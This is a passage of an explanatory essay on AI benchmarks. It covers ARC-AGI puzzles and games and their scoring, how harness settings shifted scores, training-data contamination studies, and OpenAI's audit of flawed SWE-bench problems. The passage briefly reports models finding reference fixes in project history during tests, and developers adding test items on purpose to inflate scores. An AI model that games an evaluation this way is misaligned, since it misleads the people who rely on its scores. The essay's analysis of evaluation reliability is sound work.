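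Human categories are easier to defend as a checklist. If people can remember last week's meeting and a model can't, the model lacks something people have, however its abilities are organised inside. Burnell and colleagues take this approach, judging a system by what it can do rather than how it does it. But they acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Without that evidence, a high reasoning score shows that a model did well on the test's reasoning tasks, but is a less certain guide to how well it would reason in a job.

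## Tests built from unfamiliar problems

IQ tests and ability profiles measure what a model can already do, however much training it took. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score need not reflect intelligence, because enough training data can bring a model to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead, and published a set of puzzles to test this. AI models took five years to do well on those puzzles. They took less than six months to reach almost 100% on the newest test in the series, though only with software that lets them keep their reasoning from one move to the next.

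### Skill and learning efficiency

Suppose two chess players reach the same rating, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent because it learned from much less experience. A program with a built-in library of expert moves may play well without any practice, but its programmers supplied that expertise. A fair test therefore has to control for what the test-taker knew beforehand and how much it has practised.

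This is hard to do with a language model, because nobody knows how much of its training text amounts to practice for a given task. Chollet therefore wrote tasks that need only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape can be symmetrical. Each task also has its own rule, so memorising other tasks doesn't reveal the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the foundation, says the design was meant to block the memorisation that had produced superhuman scores elsewhere.

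### From 0% to near saturation on grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest, repainted in the colour of the smallest. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

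The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, so four years of larger pretraining runs had raised language models' scores very little. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute to answer.

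If o3 shared GPT-4o's base model, as SemiAnalysis reports, the jump came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not from more pretraining. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained this early version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may also explain some of the jump.

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% in April 2026, according to the website There's An AI For That. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

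Much cheaper systems also do well now. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on private puzzles in the Foundation's 2026 contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. One entry, a model with only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a separate public leaderboard. GPT-5, which could write code and discuss history, had scored no more than 18% on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier. If a small specialized model can beat a much more versatile one, a high score on these puzzles is not enough to show general intelligence.

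### ARC-AGI-3 and its games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. In ls20, for example, the player has to discover that a symbol must travel across a map and change along the way until it matches another object. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

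The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In a 2025 trial with six early games, the best entry scored 12.58% by guided guessing and used more than 250,000 actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). For the final version, the designers aimed to keep random play from winning a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

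Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the contest. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

The Foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Because of this rule, the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. The results for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished one of the hardest.

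### Scoring actions against people

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it wins. If the model finishes a level in *a* actions, and the median person who finished that level took *h*, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

A model that matches the median gets 100%. If it needs twice as many actions it gets 25%, and if it needs five times as many it gets 4%, after which the software ends the attempt. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

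Later levels count for more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that finishes only the first three at the median human pace scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 10%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so speed on easy levels doesn't make up for failing hard ones. The overall score is the average across games.

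The median *h* excludes everyone who failed the level, so on hard levels it reflects how the stronger players did. Matching it on every level is therefore much harder than playing as well as the average participant. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average participant scored about 48% on the public games.

In another respect, the formula favours the models, because it counts actions but not thinking. A model can write thousands of tokens before each move without lowering its score. The human players were asked to stop after about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they made, so they had a reason to try things quickly. The score measures how much experience of a game a player needs, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, but it doesn't account for the cost of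 the computation or what the model learned beforehand.

### Why the first models failed

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For comparison, if every game had five levels, a model that finished only the first level of each at the median human pace would score about 6.7%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but couldn't turn this into a plan. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

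The models also confused new games with existing ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted moves as a result. Sometimes a model won a level by luck and inferred the wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects of the right shape into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

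These look like the mistakes of a system that relies on familiar patterns, as we would expect from Chollet's argument. But some may have had a simpler cause in the harness, the software that controls what a model is shown, what it can keep in memory and what tools it can use during a test.

### How the harness changed the scores

OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the record of a game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again before each move.

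OpenAI then switched on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens. The Foundation had criticised GPT-5.5 for repeatedly reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, which a model might well do if it can't see its earlier reasoning.

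The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored on the official test a few days earlier. The two scores come from different games and different harnesses. OpenAI used the public games, which are easier, so the comparison doesn't show that its model was better.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the Foundation tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table gives some of the scores and total costs for hidden games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

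| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did far better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than it ever did in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper, because the model didn't have to repeat its thinking. Even so, they cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus the $5 for a success.

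At maximum effort in the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to win. It now reports that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's efficiency may come from its notes, which used a compact shorthand it had invented for object positions, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. This let it do what Opus 4.7 had failed to do in the painting game.

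### Which harness is fairer

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter comes closer to the conditions in which the human players took the test. The Standard harness is more like having someone who forgets everything after each move play from a notebook. But it is the same for every developer's model, and the Foundation believes that a truly general system should be able to cope with it. The Foundation now publishes both scores.

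Chollet rejects software made specially for the test. According to The Decoder, he accepts general features that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. When a model relies on special software, much of the skill may belong to the people who designed the software. In an experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers at Duke University built such software, called a harness, after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different one the model scored 0% with or without it.

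The contest allows special software, and its results show how much good design can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open Qwen model, that scored 75.56% on a public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours on a single processor. The system tests ideas about the rules with short bursts of moves and writes what it learns to files, including the ideas it has ruled out. According to Frieder, no single component explains the score.

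### Comparing March with November

In the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in about eight weeks, which is very fast. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but Astra got that score with the adapter. The adapter's features alone don't explain the 99.9%, because Sol reached only 38.3% with similar features on easier games.

The scoring has also changed since the launch. In March, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count, and no level could earn more than 100%. In April, the Foundation switched to the median player's count and raised the cap to 115%, partly because one lucky human run could set an unreasonable standard. It estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, but they could add more for a model that finishes most levels. If the second-best player took 14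 actions and the median player took 20, a model that took 20 would get 49% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. GPT-6 Astra's adapter score probably depends little on this, because the model used about half as many actions as the median player. The effect on its Standard score is harder to judge.

The higher cap also lets a model score 100% overall without matching the median on every level, because very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another in the same game.

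Several later models have matched GPT-6 Astra in the adapter, but the Standard harness still separates them:

| Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming a harness, but it is almost certainly the adapter score, since the Standard score is 81.2%. Which model is best therefore depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead when models have to rely on their own notes, while the adapter version is close to saturation.

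### Practice on similar tasks

A test of learning works only if the tasks are new to the test-taker. The Foundation believes that frontier models have had a lot of practice on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers by computer, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat this millions of times. Few of the private puzzles would then be unfamiliar to the model, even though they had stayed secret.

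The Foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a puzzle, the model used "green" for the number 3 and "magenta" for 6. This is the standard colour code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. Gemini had evidently learned from ARC material, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have been public since 2019. The colours don't show that Google trained on the material deliberately, or how much the training raised the score.

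Some current models do well on the puzzles and very badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Practice could explain this gap, but so could the games' greater difficulty or a harness that loses the model's reasoning.

Developers have less material to copy for ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden. Testing a commercial model still requires sending hidden games to its developer's servers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in June the Foundation at first declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required the company to retain the questions.

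A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar invented games. The Foundation tries to discount scores obtained this way, but its analysis of GPT-6 Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model like this. Such training would make the result weaker evidence of a general ability to learn, though the model would still have had to work out the rules of each hidden game, and it did so in fewer moves than most of the people who succeeded. Some evidence also comes from outside the series. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, though that data could have included material about the first Slay the Spire.

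### Why the Foundation does not call it AGI

In the spring of 2026, the Foundation argued that models could reason well only in areas their training had covered, and that highly efficient adaptation was "still well outside our reach". GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence against the broadest form of that view, unless the model had practised on very similar games. The Foundation calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but still holds, as it did when it launched the test, that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

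Its reason is that the games are a narrow sample of what people can learn. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal. A person starting a new job may face undefined goals and colleagues who change their minds. A system that failed at simple games would fall short of the definition, but one that succeeded might still be unable to learn the job.

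The games in ARC-AGI-3 also test learning over minutes rather than months. A person who learns a game can usually still play it a week later, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The technical report calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target by definition, and critics could say that the Foundation is moving the goalposts. But the definition also implies an end point, because there would be no gap left to measure if people could no longer write tasks that humans learn more easily than AI does.

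## When test questions or close copies are in the training data

Most benchmarks are easier to practise for than ARC-AGI-3, because their questions and often their answers are on the public web. Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions, answers or close equivalents are in a model's training data. The model can then score well because it has memorised the answer or learned to solve a nearly identical problem. Developers filter training data for copied test questions, but the filters miss almost all the reworded ones.

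### Copies, duplicates and practice

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They distinguish exact copies of test items from semantic duplicates.

An exact copy repeats a test item word for word, apart from formatting. The team found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training stage. Olmo's developers have since corrected the mistake.

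A semantic duplicate of a test item is the same problem in different words, or a more general problem, so a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems for beginners, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A text in Olmo 3's training data contains the problem of finding the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

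Training data can also include the same type of task as a test without including the test's own problems. Olmo 3's training data contain many logic puzzles like those in the ZebraLogic benchmark but far simpler. These puzzles train the model in the format and method but don't give it the benchmark's answers. This is fair preparation if the benchmark is meant to measure skill at logic puzzles, but it makes the score a poor measure of general reasoning.

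Test items can get into training data in several ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists benchmark files that developers accidentally collect from the web, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, and later training sets that imitate the benchmark's format. Some developers also add test items on purpose to get a higher score.

### Why rewording defeats the filters

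Developers usually filter by searching for long sequences of words that appear in both a training text and a test item. GPT-3's developers used sequences of 13 words, and others have reported lengths from 10 to 20. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for matching stretches of 50 characters.

Suppose a test includes the question "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and 9 in the afternoon at 3 euros each. How much does she earn?" A filter for 13-word sequences would catch any web page that repeats the first sentence. It would miss a page with the question "At 3 euros a loaf, what does a baker take for 12 loaves before lunch and 9 after?" The answer is still 63 euros, but the longest sequence the two versions share is three words, "at 3 euros". A filter for three-word sequences would catch the second version, but it would also remove any page that contains "in the morning", and with thousands of test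 items it would delete most of the web.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on the semantic duplicates they found. The table shows the share that each filter removed. CodeForces is a set of problems from programming competitions.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
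| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These figures may understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already removed any duplicates their own filtering caught. Even so, the filters can't catch the duplicates that remained. The team checked the documentation for nine model releases, and only Gemini 2.5's mentions filtering by meaning, without giving details.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

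To find reworded problems, the team used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The team processed 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages. They then took the 100 closest matches to each test problem from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each match was a duplicate.

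All the MBPP problems and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. None were found for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries and other stories that require reasoning.

The judge made few mistakes on pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, wrongly accepting at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But with up to 500 candidates per problem, even a low error rate will produce some false matches, so the team had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. The MBPP figure is unlikely to be far off, because the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. This was true of only 28% of CodeForces problems, so the 76% figure depends more on the judge's accuracy. Both figures could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the team searched only a hundredth of the pretraining text.

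The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Programming courses teach algorithms because each one solves many problems, so some of what is counted as contamination could equally be described as learning a general method.

### Gains on questions the model had not seen

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a control test, a different benchmark from a related field. The table shows scores in percent on the unseen half and the control test. Ranges cover several ways of making duplicates.

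| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After semantic duplicates | Control before | Control after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 50.1 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions it had never seen, but not on the control test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", because the model learns something that works across the benchmark but not outside it. Training on other texts whose embeddings were close to the MuSR questions barely changed the score, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the improvement.

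The other benchmarks had different results. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles did not raise the score, and those made one way lowered it by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised the control score by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP, so the model seems to have become better at programming in general.

The evidence for little carry-over therefore comes from MuSR and ZebraLogic, and both had weak control tests. The control for MuSR was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance, so it may have been too hard to show any improvement. The control for ZebraLogic used science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

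A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a typical MBPP problem, about 40% were semantic duplicates, which comes to 4 in every 10,000 texts. The team applied this rate to MuSR's murder mysteries. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 questions. In another version they used exact copies. After ten passes through the data, the models had these scores on 125 other murder mysteries:

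| Model | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. Exact copies had about the same effect in the two Qwen models. The Olmo result is the least certain, because the clean and contaminated versions did not differ halfway through training, and part of the final gap came from the clean model getting worse.

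The rate is realistic for MBPP, since beginners' programming problems are very common online. It may be unrealistic for MuSR's murder mysteries, since Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. These models also have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a frontier model. Frontier developers train on more text, and many use models to rephrase it, so their data may contain more duplicates than Olmo's. Spiesberger and colleagues claim that an unknown part of the progress on benchmarks comes from contamination, but they warn against reading their results as proof that the progress is an illusion.

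### Repetition, model size and forgetting

The effect of exact copies depends on how often they occur, how large the model is and how much other text it trains on. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on text into which they had inserted questions from seven benchmarks. With the Chinchilla balance of about 20 tokens per parameter, the models had these scores:

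| Parameters | Questions not in the data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points to the smallest model's score and nearly 16 to the largest model's. A chart of scores against model size would therefore exaggerate the benefit of scale if the test was contaminated.

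Training on more fresh text removes most or all of the gain from copied test questions. For the smallest model, 12 copies of each question added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text but made no measurable difference at 15 times. Bordt and colleagues also added copies partway through training a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of that gain had disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the basic experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and found that 4 copies added about one point and 144 copies added 19.

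Since developers now use far more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, a few copies early in pretraining probably do little harm. Late copies are more serious because little training follows in which the model could forget them. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of English and French models, reports that adding complete test sets near the end of training substantially affected scores. The exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's last training stage.

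A model needs more repetition to memorize a long solution than to memorize which of four options is right. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with full solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of a model trained on none, and at around 100 copies they jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than is likely by accident.

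When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models scored almost zero. This seems to contradict Spiesberger and colleagues' finding that their models improved on questions they had never seen. Model size may explain the difference. A model with 344 million parameters can't do competition mathematics, so it can succeed only by memorising, while a model 20 times larger can learn a method from the examples.

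### Why detection fails for reasoning models

Researchers who can't see the training data have to look for signs of contamination in the model's output. Most detection methods assume that a model gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on. They compare the model's probabilities for the suspected questions with those for similar questions that can't have been in the training data, and a clear gap suggests contamination.

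Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods for detecting contamination on models they had contaminated themselves. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate worked solutions, including solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. This raised its average score by 8.8 points compared with training on clean data. At that stage, the best method distinguished seen from unseen questions 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

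The researchers then gave the model a short period of reinforcement learning on clean problems. The more reinforcement learning they did, the fainter the signs of contamination became. The model retained what it had learned, because it still scored 5 points higher than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to the part of the algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. When they used a simpler method without that limit, the gap between seen and unseen questions remained.

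Detection was even harder when they contaminated a reasoning model after the rest of its training. Nearly all the methods did little better than guessing, because the model had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind. This fits the MuSR results, where scores rose equally on both halves. A detector that looks for a difference between seen and unseen questions will find nothing if training on some questions improves the model's performance equally on all of them.

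New methods use other signs of contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how varied a model's word choices are, since reinforcement learning tends to make them less varied on the problems used in training. *LaRA* (2026) examines the model's internal activity, which outsiders can't do with a proprietary model. For now, searching the training data is much more reliable than questioning the model, but for most leading models, only the developers can do it.

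### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was one of two faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests, most of which come from the developers who made the original fix.

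OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
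| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixes the bug but picks another name fails. Another problem describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.

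The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that fixed every bug exactly as described, and never guessed an unstated requirement, could score no more than about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by having GPT-5 question them about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some published repairs. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave the description and repair for one problem from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI did not publish the share of problems each model had memorized, so the audit shows that contamination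 exists but not how much it raised the scores.

Flawed tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while memory raises them. Memory helps most on the flawed problems, so the two effects don't simply cancel out. A model that remembers the name "get_annotation" passes a test that a better programmer without that memory fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned the software version that introduced an option the tests required.

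An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a ranking. One model can fix 90% of the 418 problems not found to be flawed and has memorized no answers, so it solves 376 problems and scores 75% on the full benchmark. Another can fix only 80% of the 418 but has memorized enough to pass 50 of the flawed problems, so it solves 384 and scores 77%, even though it is worse at programming.

Scores soon passed the apparent limit. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos system card preview*. That leaves about 30 failures, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed problems. *Benchmark Contamination* explains that Anthropic had a model compare each answer with the published repair and estimate the probability that Mythos had memorised it. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's report, says that Mythos kept its lead however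 strictly Anthropic removed the suspicious answers. This is good evidence that copied code doesn't explain the improvement. It is weaker evidence against subtler help from memory, such as remembering a function's name, which may leave little trace in the rest of the code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken, and a separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% unsolvable. A few tests are so incomplete that they accept unfinished work, which raises scores. Filtering the training data can't stop models from finding the correct solution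 in the project's history during the test, as some had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Private, fresh and generated tests

Keeping a test private is the best protection against exact copies. The gap between o3's scores on public and private IQ tests shows how much difference this may make. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers mark, although this is expensive. People who publish a test can protect it with a password, or put a canary string, a unique series of characters, in every file so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. The string works only if developers search for it and people who copy the questions copy the string too.

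Keeping test questions private can't keep semantic duplicates out of the training data, because other people may already have published problems that need the same solution. It also can't prevent a model from being trained on the same type of task. Gemini showed this when it used the standard colour code for ARC puzzles without being given it.

Freshly written tests have a similar weakness. If the questions appeared after a model's training data ended, the model can't have seen them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has this advantage and may have been chosen for it. But new competition problems often need familiar techniques, and exams may vary in difficulty from year to year, which makes it hard to measure progress.

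A program can also generate new questions for every test, so that memorised answers don't help. MuSR's program, for example, builds stories from logical outlines. However, models still gained 10 to 20 points on MuSR questions they had not seen. If a generator always produces the same kind of problem, developers can train models on its output and get high scores without much improvement on other tasks.

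Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each benchmark alongside a control test on which models score well above chance. If a model improves on the benchmark but not on the control, its gain is probably shallow. Zhang and colleagues used another remedy, giving every model the same practice before the test. This makes comparisons fairer, though it doesn't show how a model would do without practice.

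### Which claims about generality survive

Contamination only slightly weakens the claim that models have a broad range of useful skills. A model that learned to write short programs from thousands of duplicates can still write short programs, and the improvement on MBPP's control test suggests some of this skill carries over. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that models may be useful even if their generalisation is mostly shallow, because developers can try to include every common task in the training data.

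Contamination casts much more doubt on the claim that models can handle unfamiliar problems, since a high score on a public reasoning test may come from practice on problems of the same kind. Small score differences between models are also unreliable when the models may have seen different numbers of test items. Even correlations between benchmarks could be partly due to contamination, because a developer who collects more web text will probably pick up more items from every public test.

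The strongest evidence of ability on new problems comes from tasks that had no published answer when the model was trained. The open mathematical problems that models have solved meet this condition. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 come close, although developers could have trained their models on similar games.

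## How the choice and marking of tasks shape the result

Even a benchmark that no model has seen in training covers only a tiny part of what people might want AI to do. The choice of tasks can make an improvement look larger or smaller than it is, and the marking rule can change which model ranks first.

### Sampling from an undefined population

Benchmark designers use the tasks they can collect, because nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence from which to draw a random sample. A pollster can draw names at random from the electoral roll, and so can estimate the views of the whole electorate with a known margin of error. The usual standard error on a benchmark score allows for chance in which questions the designers collected, but not for the kinds of task they left out.

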